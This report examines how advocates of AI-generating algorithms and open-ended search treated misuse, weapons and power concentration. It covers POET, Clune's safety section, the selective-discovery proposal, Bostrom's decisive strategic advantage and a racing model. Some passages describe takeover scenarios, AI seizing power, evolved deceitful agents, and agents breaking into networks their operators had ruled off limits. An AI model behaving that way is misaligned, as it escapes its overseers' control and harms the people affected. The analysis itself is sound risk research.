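# Misuse, weapons and power concentration in the writings of AI-generating algorithm advocates

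## What an AI-generating algorithm is, and the three dangers in question

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is an algorithm that learns by itself how to produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as a human being or smarter. The name comes from the computer scientist Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, who argued in *AI-GAs* (2019) that researchers should treat creating such an algorithm as a grand challenge in its own right. A fairly small group of researchers, several of whom came to AI from the study of artificial evolution, have argued for the same route or a similar one. If the route works, people will be able to use the resulting AI to commit crimes, fight wars, or gain power over everyone else. Whether the idea's supporters have said anything particular about those dangers depends on how the method works and on where one draws the lines between the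 dangers.

### Two paths to general AI

Clune contrasts the AI-GA with what he calls the manual path, which he thought nearly all machine learning research followed. Researchers on that path first invent the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time, such as an attention mechanism, a form of memory, or a better way to set a network's starting weights. Clune lists dozens of these parts and calls the list very partial. Researchers must then combine the parts, and he thinks people rarely discuss how hard that would be. A part that works well with some parts works badly with others, most of them are black boxes, and a machine with hundreds of them would be very hard to debug. He compares the effort to the Apollo programme.

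On the AI-GA path, an algorithm does the inventing. Clune's case for it rests largely on two observations. The first is that learned parts of AI systems keep outperforming hand-designed ones. In computer vision, researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. The second is that natural evolution, a very simple procedure, has already produced general intelligence once. Clune is firm, though, that an AI-GA need not use an evolutionary algorithm and that other optimisers could do the job. He thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that the AI-GA path was more likely to reach general intelligence first, and he expected the manual path to give society the more useful systems in the meantime. He also expected the paths to mix until it became hard to say which one a given project was on.

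An AI-GA has to automate three things, which Clune calls pillars. The first is architecture, the way a network's artificial neurons connect. In architecture search, a program proposes many designs, tests them and keeps the best. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021), a magazine article on Clune's idea, gives the example of a 2018 search by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google that produced an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs.

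The second pillar is the learning algorithm. Chelsea Finn at Berkeley and her colleagues built a method called MAML, which nests one learning process inside another. The inner process trains on a task as usual. The outer process adjusts the starting point based on the results, so that the next unfamiliar task takes less practice. According to Heaven, Finn hopes that a robot that has learned to walk on flat ground could then learn to walk on slopes or grass with very little extra training.

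The third pillar is the training environment, which consists of the tasks or worlds an agent learns in, their order, and the reward that defines success. Clune considers this the hardest and least studied pillar. His main example is a program called POET.

### How POET works

POET invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), with Clune and Kenneth Stanley as senior authors.

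A run begins with a single pair, a perfectly flat course and a walker whose controlling network has random weights. From there the program goes round a loop:

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, with a higher stump, say, or a wider gap. Only a course whose own walker already scores 200 or more may have offspring. (A walker has solved a course when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.) The program tries a walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score falls below 50, which means too hard, or above 300, which means too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike the ones it has already seen.
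2. It trains every walker a little further on its own course.
3. It tries walkers out on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor's network takes over.

The swapping matters a great deal. In one run, a walker on the flat course had learned to move in a half-kneeling crouch, which was good enough there. At iteration 400, the program created a new course with small stumps and copied the walker into it, where it kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the program copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. Given 3,000 iterations, the crouching gait scored 309 and the upright one 349.

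Wang and colleagues also tested whether inventing courses was necessary. They took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, five times. These walkers all scored 40 or less because they learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Training on a straight sequence of gradually harder courses, with the same computing budget, often reached the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones. When the researchers switched off the swapping, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

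POET is still a small demonstration, set entirely in a two-dimensional cartoon world. It can vary its stumps and gaps indefinitely but will never produce a door or a game of chess, a limit that Clune himself points out. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity against optimisation.

### Open-ended search and its cost

POET is an attempt at open-ended search, a search process meant to keep producing new and varied results without a fixed end goal. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, explain the idea through evolution, which they describe as a single run of a single algorithm that has kept inventing for billions of years. They attribute this continued invention to solutions creating new problems. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence created an opening for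 giraffes, which feed on them.

Stanley and Joel Lehman's earlier algorithm, novelty search, achieved only part of this. It rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones, and it produced walking in simulated bipeds that initially could not walk. But it works inside a fixed world, and once it has found the interesting behaviours possible there, it can't make further progress. The subject developed within artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, and was only beginning to influence machine learning when *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* appeared in 2020.

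*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition than "new and varied". In it, an observer watches a system produce artifacts (designs, strategies, programs) one after another and, after seeing the first t, tries to predict artifact number T. L(t, T) is the observer's expected error.

- The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). An observer who stops learning will always meet something more surprising further on.
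- The system is learnable if L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Watching for longer always helps.

An open-ended system produces things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing static isn't novel, because once the observer works out that it is noise, there is nothing left to discover. A television that keeps switching to random, unrelated channels isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is open-ended, but only within Go. Hughes and colleagues want to overcome this narrowness by combining open-ended search with foundation models, which are large models trained on internet-scale data that have learned something about what people find interesting.

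Open-ended search and AI-GAs overlap but are not the same. Clune gives the examples of an AI-GA that stops as soon as it produces something that can pass the Turing test, and an open-ended algorithm that composes new music forever but never produces general AI.

Both tend to use enormous amounts of compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems, because they nest one loop inside another. The inner loop trains one learner. The outer loop changes the learner, its learning rule or its tasks, and testing whether a change helped requires more inner training. POET, for example, trains stick figures to walk across rough ground. With 20 courses active and 512 variants of each walker to try at every training step, one turn of the loop takes about 10,000 trial walks. A run lasted up to 25,200 turns, or roughly a quarter of a billion walks, which took ten days on 256 processor cores.

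Clune accepts that an AI-GA would need a lot of compute. He argues that evolution was also slow and wasteful, yet produced brains that learn from a handful of examples, and that an AI-GA's outer loop would likewise be wasteful but produce a quick learner. He acknowledges that generating good environments might take orders of magnitude more compute than anyone had when he wrote, but he bets that researchers will find shortcuts that evolution lacked. If he is right, whoever makes the AI will need most of the compute, and whoever uses it afterwards will need much less.

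### Who counts as an advocate

In this report, an advocate is a researcher who has argued in print for pursuing AI-GAs or open-ended search as a route to general AI. Clune is the clearest example. Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros also qualify because they suggested in a 2017 essay that open-endedness could be a path to AI, or even the path. Stanley made the broader case for open-endedness again in *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019), which places it beside AI among the great computational challenges. Edward Hughes, Tim Rocktäschel and their co-authors at Google DeepMind make the strongest claim, that superhuman AI requires open-endedness. Co-authors of all these works count as advocates, but an engineer who runs an architecture search to improve an image classifier does not.

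The advocates do not all have the same goal. Stanley and colleagues see AI as one possible product of a broader quest that also includes music, buildings and game worlds, and this may affect how much they write about armies or monopolies.

### Three dangers that come from people

Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The user is typically a criminal or a terrorist, and the harm falls on chosen victims or bystanders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines it in nearly the same words. The cases it documents include fraudsters who used AI to impersonate people and got executives to transfer millions.

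Weaponization is the development or use of AI by armed forces or armed groups as a weapon or as part of one. It is carried out by soldiers, defence ministries and their contractors, or by insurgents, and it harms the enemy and any civilians nearby. Most of it differs from misuse because the state doing it usually considers it legitimate, so safeguards against "bad actors" do little to restrain military customers. Weaponization and misuse can overlap, as when a terrorist group builds a weapon with AI's help.

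Power concentration is a large and lasting shift of economic, political or military power to a small group because of the AI it controls. The group may be a company, a government or a faction inside one. Everyone outside it loses something, perhaps income or the ability to refuse what the group wants. This can happen without anyone intending harm or breaking a law.

In all three, the AI may be doing exactly what its operators want. Loss of control is the opposite case: harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people running it. (Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems escape everyone's control and getting it back is extremely costly or impossible.)

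Suppose a version of POET keeps generating better-defended computer networks and trains agents to break into them. If a gang rents the agents to rob hospitals, that is misuse. If a military cyber command turns them on an enemy's railways, it has used them as a weapon. If the owner keeps the agents to itself and within a few years every government depends on that one firm for its defences, that is power concentration, though the firm may have done nothing wrong. If the agents leave the exercise and break into real networks that their operators had told them to leave alone, the operators have lost control.

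Real cases can fit more than one category. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Their chapter on risks, which they say is not exhaustive, has no separate section on military use or power concentration, so a comparison on those two topics has to draw on other parts of the literature.

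### Generic and specific warnings

An advocate's warning that powerful AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands may well be right, but it is generic, because it applies equally to AI that engineers build by hand. An advocate gives a specific warning by naming a feature of automatically generated AI and explaining how that feature changes the likelihood of a harm, its severity, or the chances of preventing it. Clune makes a similar distinction in his paper's safety section, where he sets aside the general question of whether anyone should build general AI and discusses only issues he considers unique to the AI-GA path.

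An invented example of a generic warning is "Terrorists could use general AI to plan an attack on a power grid," which applies equally to any other capable AI. An invented example of a specific warning is "An AI-GA makes up its own training tasks, so it could learn to attack a power grid even if its makers had kept every document on the subject out of its training data." The second warning is about a particular feature, generated environments, and a safeguard that would stop working because of it, filtering the training data. It might still be false, and a generic warning could easily be truer or more urgent, because the test only sorts warnings by what they are about.

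Complaints about compute are hard to classify. The complaint that only the rich could afford to run an AI-GA also applies to today's ordinary methods, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch with them at hundreds of millions of dollars. The complaint would be specific to AI-GAs only if it depended on the outer loop. For instance, one could argue that an automated search can keep turning extra compute into extra capability when a team of engineers would have to wait for its next idea, so a lead in compute is worth more on this path than on the manual one.

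## 2017 to 2020: what the founding papers say about harmful use

The early papers on AI-GAs and open-ended search contain specific warnings, some quite alarming, but nearly all are about what the AI might do by itself rather than what a person might do with it. The fullest discussion is the section on safety and ethics near the end of Clune's paper.

### Clune's safety section, in order

Clune leaves aside the question of whether anyone should build general AI, pointing readers to five works on it, including an essay on the ethics of AI by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then turns to the AI-GA path.

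Clune thinks the largest problem is that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than people. He thinks its progress might be less gradual and predictable than many researchers expect of AI, because it needs the right ingredients as well as enough compute. The same amount of compute might achieve very little until somebody adds the last missing ingredient, and then be enough to set off an open-ended process. Clune says the science-fiction story of a researcher who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find it has created sentient life is far more conceivable on this path than on the manual one. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he allowed for a jump that nobody saw coming.

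Clune's next concern is the AI's values. People have less control over a mind produced by a search than over a machine they build piece by piece, and some ways of running the search could make this worse. He imagines a researcher who copies the ruthless competition of natural evolution and ends up with a violent, jealous and deceitful AI, because those traits helped it survive in its simulated world. The researcher needn't have wanted this, or even noticed that the incentives encouraged it.

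Clune expects an AI-GA to produce a machine whose workings nobody understands, but he isn't sure how much this adds to the danger. Neural networks built on the manual path are black boxes too, and once they are large enough, being slightly harder to understand may make no difference. He expects people to work out eventually how these artificial brains function. Safety requires that understanding around the time the first very powerful ones appear, but he thinks it could take many years longer.

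Clune concludes that AI-GAs need their own safety research, and that the people building them should do some of it and stay in constant contact with safety researchers. After defending his decision to publish, he turns to the suffering of virtual agents. Animals went through enormous pain before evolution produced human intelligence, and an algorithm modelled on evolution might cause similar pain to simulated creatures that can feel. He asks whether society should ban research into such algorithms to protect these creatures, which is the only ban he raises in the section.

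Clune released the paper in May 2019 and revised it in early 2020. The revised text has no passage on malicious use, military use, or the advantage that whoever builds an AI-GA first might gain. He often asks which method will reach general AI first, but never whether it matters which company or country gets there. Towards the end of the section, he says nobody knows whether a future general AI will feel, what its values might be, or what it might intend towards us, but he doesn't mention what its owner might intend.

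### Passages that come close

Clune comes closest to warning about people's conduct when he returns to the violent simulated worlds. He expects that some organisations or individuals may have an incentive to use brutal competition despite the risks if it is a faster way to a working AI-GA, or if people merely think it is. That choice would be reckless rather than malicious, because the builder wants an AI-GA that works and tolerates a nasty one. To warn about misuse, Clune would have to consider a builder who wants the nastiness, such as an army that runs the same simulation to get a good fighter, and to warn about power, he would have to say what the hurried organisation hopes to win. He describes the incentive but does not go on to a worry particular to this path, which is that if the most dangerous method were also the quickest, the least careful builder would tend to get general AI first.

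Clune treats the sudden jump purely as a danger that the experiment gets out of hand, but it could also lead to a warning about power. If the jump happened at one company, that company might have an enormous lead, because rivals who didn't think an AI-GA was in sight would have made no effort to keep up and governments would have written no rules. However, a builder who hasn't noticed the jump can't take advantage of it. And if the missing ingredient was an idea and not a bigger computer, anyone with similar hardware could catch up as soon as the idea leaked.

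Clune's main concern about compute is when enough of it will arrive. He calls the AI-GA's need for it a major drawback, because the manual path uses compute more efficiently and might succeed before there is enough. He says he would be much more confident that AI-GAs would succeed first if vastly more compute became available tomorrow. He refers to the compute that "we" can expect in the coming decades, as though everyone would share it. His argument would become a warning about power concentration if he added that particular companies and governments own the computers, and that those with the most would probably succeed first. He does mention that DeepMind and OpenAI are well funded, but only to point out that even they mostly organise their work into small teams that publish regularly.

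Clune also argues that the AI-GA path might be faster because a small team can start right away on algorithms that might produce general AI, whereas the manual path would eventually need a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. He again does not mention that a small team is easier to hide and could belong to a criminal gang. An inspector could find an Apollo-sized project from its payroll, but would have a much harder time finding five people with an algorithm.

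Clune discusses compute and small teams for other purposes and doesn't connect the two, but together his remarks suggest that the main danger depends on the price of compute. If compute stays scarce, a small team might design an AI-GA but only a very large organization could run it, and the worry would be power concentration. If compute becomes cheap, many small groups could run one, and misuse would be the bigger worry.

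Some of Clune's technical examples also come close to misuse. To explain why it helps to reward new behaviour, he imagines robots in a simulated San Francisco that earn rewards by reaching places no robot has reached before. They would have to learn to climb stairs, take lifts, cross streets and pick locks. A designer who rewarded only reaching new places would therefore also train a skill useful for burglary. Clune mentions lock-picking without comment, and the example falls short of a warning about misuse because nobody in it uses the trained robot to break into a real house.

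Another example is Generative Teaching Networks, neural networks that generate training data for other networks. Clune and his colleagues had one generate data to teach a student network to read handwritten digits. The data looked nothing like digits to a person, yet the student learned to read real digits from it four times faster than it did from real examples. This could matter a great deal to anyone trying to police AI, because an inspector who looked through the training data might have no idea what the student was learning. Clune instead wonders whether patterns like these could quickly teach skills to human brains, and mentions Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which a pattern of data works as a weapon against people's minds. This is the closest the paper comes to discussing a weapon, and he mentions it out of curiosity about fast learning.

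### The decision to publish

Clune knew that his paper might speed up research he considered more dangerous than ordinary research. He says the decision to make the idea public wasn't easy, and he discussed it at length with people he describes as very intelligent who disagreed with it. He doesn't say exactly what worried them, so it is impossible to tell whether misuse came up.

He gives three reasons for going ahead. He believes technology does more good than harm, though he admits this one could be an exception. He thinks society can prepare better if it knows about the path and its risks. And he finds it hard to imagine people leaving the path alone if it is the fastest, because he struggles to think of a powerful technology that humanity didn't invent soon after it became able to. In his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he still expects people to invent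 the technology one way or another and still thinks the benefits are more likely to outweigh the risks.

The second reason assumes that society as a whole will learn about a danger and prepare for it. A warning about misuse would also have to allow for readers who learn about the same method and use it to hurt people. Clune does say that he doesn't want these issues to remain the secret knowledge of a few experts. This touches on power, but only on who knows about AI-GAs, and he doesn't ask who would own one. The paper also mentions further ideas for how to reward a program that invents training environments, which Clune says he can't share because his team is still working on them, and he doesn't cite safety as a reason.

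In the acknowledgements, Clune thanks many people for discussions or comments, including Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had both co-written the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. The bibliography includes an earlier article by Brundage on responsible innovation but not that report. These connections make it unlikely that Clune hadn't heard of the subject, though they don't show that either man raised misuse with him or approved of the paper. More probably, he thought the subject belonged somewhere else.

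### Weapons as a side effect of free research

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), which Clune wrote with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, is the only founding paper that mentions real weapons, and it does so almost in spite of its definition of safety.

Ecoffet and colleagues define AI safety as the search for technical solutions to problems that make an AI's behaviour diverge from its designer's intentions. They divide those problems up by distinguishing three kinds of goal:

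- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, such as a useful general AI.
- The explicit incentives are what the program actually rewards. In evolution these would be survival and reproduction.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting creatures come to want for themselves. Humans, for example, feel hunger, which helped their ancestors survive but now contributes to more deaths from obesity and drug addiction than from starvation in rich countries.

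Things go wrong when these goals differ. The authors add that the ideal objective implicitly includes safety, because somebody trying to solve a real problem or build general AI likely intends to do it without causing harm. That is a reasonable assumption about most researchers, but it leaves out misuse. If a terrorist sets up an open-ended search and it produces exactly the agent the terrorist wanted, all the goals match and nothing counts as a failure under this scheme.

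Ecoffet and colleagues mention weapons when comparing two imaginary societies, each trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists follow every intellectual interest and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency largely decides what scientists work on and restricts what they can tell each other. Ecoffet and colleagues think the controlled society would make very little progress, but the free one might make discoveries that perhaps ought not to be made, such as more effective methods of harm like biological or nuclear weapons. They don't favor either society, and use the comparison to show that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation that gives the most benefit with the least risk.

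The societies stand for search algorithms, and the comparison partly makes a specific warning about misuse. A search without a fixed goal looks everywhere, so it may find a weapon on the way to something else, even if nobody asked for one. In the usual account of misuse, somebody asks an AI for a weapon and the AI helps. Open-ended search differs from ordinary training here, because an algorithm that pursues a single target is less likely to find a weapon by accident. But the authors call the results regrettable side effects of openness, and they don't discuss the person who uses the weapon.

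Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest learning from two professions that handle dangerous knowledge. In computer security, people who find a flaw in a program try to disclose it responsibly, which often means telling the program's makers before the public. In biodefence, researchers who look for protection against biological and chemical weapons must decide which experiments are responsible to do, and how to balance secrecy against a community's need for safety information. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that these lessons may not carry over to computational search. Oddly, the paper doesn't mention the people these precautions guard against, such as criminals who would exploit a software flaw, even though both professions developed the precautions largely because of them.

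These habits would also have offered a middle course on publication. Clune had presented his choice as either telling everyone or leaving the knowledge with a few experts. A security researcher would ask who needs to know first and what they need to fix before everyone else finds out.

### The selective discovery benchmark

Ecoffet and colleagues turned part of this problem into a proposed test, which they call selective discovery. The question is whether a search can find the things people want without ever finding certain things they don't want. They suggest building the test on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts its results into niches and keeps the best one in each. An earlier experiment had used it to breed pictures, with a niche for each type of image. The test would go roughly like this:

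1. A researcher draws up one list of desirable niches and another of undesirable ones, and gives both to the search algorithm.
2. The algorithm takes a picture it has already made, changes a copy at random, and scores the copy on how well it fits the various niches.
3. If the copy beats the current champion of a niche, it replaces it.
4. The algorithm decides which niches should have more offspring. Whoever takes the test has to design this part, since it is the means of steering.
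5. The search passes if every desirable niche ends up with a high-scoring picture and no high-scoring picture for an undesirable niche has ever turned up.

To take an invented example, suppose the desirable niches are fire engines and ambulances and the undesirable one is tanks. A search that breeds from lorries may well produce tanks, because all of these are large vehicles. Breeding from buses might work better, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using relationships in meaning between niches. But blocking off tanks, and everything near them, might also block the only good route to a fire engine. Clune reports that in the picture experiment it was essential for results to move between niches, because a design stuck in one niche often becomes a breakthrough in another. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want to measure how much avoiding a niche hinders the search, at a given level of confidence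 that the avoidance will work.

They also describe a simpler version for novelty search, in which the algorithm has to discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall.

Their own example of something to avoid is an accident, in which a robot damages itself. But they say the problem applies to systems of innovation in general, so the test could also bear on misuse. For example, somebody might want a search that finds new medicines but never a new poison. The poison is in one respect a harder case than a simulated crash, which is over in a moment and hurts nobody, because a recipe for a poison stays on the computer, where someone can steal it.

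Using the idea this way would have two serious weaknesses. The researcher has to name the undesirable niches in advance, but open-ended search is attractive because it produces things nobody thought of, and a new kind of weapon wouldn't be on the list. Whoever runs the search also writes the lists, so a malicious user could swap them. Selective discovery might therefore protect well-meaning people from stumbling on something terrible, but it wouldn't stop people who are looking for it. The paper proposes the test but doesn't report running it.

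Another proposal has the same problem. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a controller that receives an exact description of what someone wants and works out which incentives would make an open-ended search produce it. They are encouraged that people bred foxes for tameness in only 30 generations. This control would make accidents less likely, but it would also make open-ended search much more useful to someone who wanted aggressive agents. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. It attributes many of the near-term risks to agents that work in simulation and then fail unexpectedly in the real world.

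### The 2017 invitation

The December 2017 essay by Stanley and colleagues is the oldest and most cheerful of the founding texts. Its one passage on safety concerns value alignment, the problem of giving a powerful AI goals that match human values. Stanley and colleagues suggest that it might be easier to evolve such values, for example in an artificial world where gentle cooperation naturally flourishes, than to define them mathematically. The essay has no warning about misuse, armies or power.

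Stanley and colleagues expect open-ended systems to generate endless alternatives in almost any area of design, including cars, medicines, robots and new computer algorithms. Companies could use them, and so could hobbyists with 3D printers. They also write that anyone who can program probably has the skills to join the research, and that even people who can't may have something to offer. "Almost any area of design" presumably includes bombs and computer viruses, but Stanley and colleagues don't say so.

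Stanley and colleagues come close to warning about misuse in two of their examples, seemingly without noticing. The first is *Galactic Arms Race*, a video game from Stanley's lab that keeps inventing new particle weapons based on how people play. The essay therefore describes a program that designs weapons without being told which ones to make, although the weapons are imaginary and meant for fun. The second is the law. Stanley and colleagues compare the legal system to an ecology in which lawmakers write rules and other people hunt for clever loopholes, and they suggest that an open-ended system could help politicians by finding the odd cases in advance. The loophole hunters could use the same system, and one more sentence saying so would have made this a warning about dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve good and bad ends.

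It would be unfair to make too much of that missing sentence. Stanley and colleagues wrote the essay to interest people in open-endedness, a field that then had very little money and hardly any researchers. Its programs at the time evolved mazes and walking robots, so they had little reason yet to worry about criminal use.

### Was misuse simply out of scope?

Clune has a similar and fairly good defence. He says he covers only risks unique to the AI-GA path. Crime, war and monopoly are possible with any powerful AI, so he had no special duty to cover them in a paper about one way of building it. A paragraph saying that terrorists might misuse general AI would have been generic, and readers could have found it elsewhere.

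One could argue that an AI-GA would be a poor tool for criminals and militaries. Clune expects its products to be hard to understand and control, and he discusses the worry that they might be too alien for people to communicate with, at least at first. Someone who wanted a reliable weapon might therefore stick to the manual path. Clune doesn't make this argument, but it would have been a defensible reason to say little about misuse.

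The defence is weakened by the fact that Clune doesn't usually drop a subject because it also comes up on the manual path. When he discusses suffering, he points out that the question of whether machines can feel arises however people build them, but he also identifies a problem specific to AI-GAs, which is that the search itself might cause pain. On opacity, he asks whether AI-GAs would make an existing problem worse. He could similarly have asked whether it matters for misuse that small teams can start work unnoticed, or that a search may find harmful things nobody requested. He doesn't ask this in the paper, so readers can't tell whether the answer would have been no.

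Clune also recommends the AI-GA path. He wants society to invest substantially more in it, concludes that the benefits of getting general AI sooner this way outweigh the risks, and argues that even a 1% to 5% chance of its being the first path to succeed would justify a corresponding share of resources. That kind of judgement has to count the risks AI-GAs share with the other path as well as those unique to them. If the AI-GA path is faster, everything that people might do with general AI also becomes possible sooner, and police forces and governments have less time to prepare. A danger can therefore be the same on both paths and still be a reason to hesitate before taking the faster one. Clune himself thinks that even unlikely catastrophes deserve discussion. He says it would be foolish not to start talking about an asteroid that had a 1% chance of ending civilisation within the next decade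 or century.

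## 2013 to 2020: what the wider risk literature had already said

By 2019, much had been written about AI in connection with crime, war and monopoly. Much of it came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. People there wrote or co-wrote a mathematical model of an AI race (2013), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a long study of malicious use (2018) and a research agenda on AI governance (2018). OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published a charter in 2018. Many of these authors worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

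### How a head start could become world domination

Bostrom's book introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thinks that whether anybody gets one depends largely on the leading project's head start over the next and on the length of the takeoff, which is the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it.

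If the takeoff lasts a few days and the leading project is months ahead, it finishes before any other begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. To estimate a realistic head start, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The Soviet Union tested an atom bomb about 49 months after the United States did, while the Americans put a person into space about a month after the Soviets. He concludes that a gap of a few months to a few years is typical.

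It gets more complicated when the takeoff and the head start are of similar length. Bostrom imagines a takeoff of twelve months and a leader who is six months ahead. It looks as though neither project can dominate, because both are in the middle of a takeoff at the same time. But he expects progress to speed up sharply at what he calls the crossover, the point after which most of the work of improving the AI comes from the AI itself. Suppose a project needs nine months to get to the crossover and three more to finish:

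- Month 0: the leader's AI reaches human level.
- Month 6: the rival's AI reaches human level.
- Month 9: the leader reaches the crossover.
- Month 12: the leader has a superintelligence. The rival is still three months short of the crossover.
- Month 15: the rival reaches the crossover, by which time the leader has had three months to shut it down.

With these numbers, any lead of more than three months has the same effect, because the last stretch takes only three months. A one-month lead doesn't, because when the leader finished, the rival would already be two months past the crossover and would need only one more month. So a fairly ordinary head start could be decisive even if the whole takeoff took a year.

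Bostrom expects a short last stretch because of a simple equation, dI/dt = O/R. I is the system's intelligence, O is the design effort going into it, and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a constant effort c and the system doubles in capability every 18 months, then R falls as 1/I, so dI/dt = cI. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as the people do, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration. It depends on R continuing to fall, and he admits that nobody knew how R would behave around human level.

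Parts of Bostrom's argument are very close to what Clune wrote five years later. Bostrom suggests that one missing insight might hold up human-level AI for a long time, and that when somebody finds it, the AI might leap from below human level to far above it. He also asks how big the winning project would be. He thinks an AI with many parts that people have to tune to work together would probably need a big project, but a small team or even one person might build an AI that depends on getting a few basic principles right. These two cases roughly match Clune's manual path and AI-GA path, but Bostrom raises them to work out who will end up in charge.

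Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a technology from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US government decided what to do with the bomb. He expects governments to nationalise any project they think is close to a takeoff, provided they notice it. AI research needs less equipment than most weapons programmes, which makes it harder to monitor, though capable researchers usually leave a trail of papers and degrees. He isn't very optimistic about a joint international project. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly to an international agency, and Stalin refused because the other countries could easily have outvoted him.

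An actor that has the advantage may not use it. The United States may have had one for several years after 1945, but it didn't take over the world. Bostrom thinks that caution, confusion and moral rules often hold human organisations back, and that an AI might have none of these. He therefore worries most about loss of control, where an AI seizes power for itself, and gives less attention to power concentration, where the AI obeys a small group of people.

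People have argued about the idea ever since. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, agreed that a very fast and surprising change could give somebody a decisive advantage. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought others would sooner confiscate a dominant firm's assets than let it take theirs. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual progress could produce a winner. Within months he decided that one of his main arguments had an important flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he set out an improved version, explained what was still wrong with it and revised his overall view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, takes the advantage more or less for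 granted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the idea, which had been a warning about racing, to argue that democracies must win the race.

### Why racing teams cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already modelled what a prize like that might do to the people chasing it. They assume that the first real AI will be extremely powerful and that precautions slow a team down. The model has these parts:

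- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
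- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting every precaution can raise a team's score by at most 1, so µ represents how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

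Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the better team chooses a safety level of 0.8, it scores 0.1. The weaker team can beat that by setting its own safety just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the better team win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it tries to win. The better team therefore has to lower its safety level. At 0.6 it scores 0.3, and the weaker team would have to go below 0.3 to beat it. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.3 to the weaker team, and losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gives up. The better team wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the better team has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

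In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The weaker team never wins in this version, but the winner is more dangerous when that team is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
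|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

The 50% comes from two effects that cancel out. When both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, a team that lowers its level by 0.01 becomes one percentage point more likely to win. With e = 1, winning instead of losing is worth 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. But it wins about half the time, and each win is now 0.01 riskier, so it also loses 0.005, and neither team has a reason to change its level.

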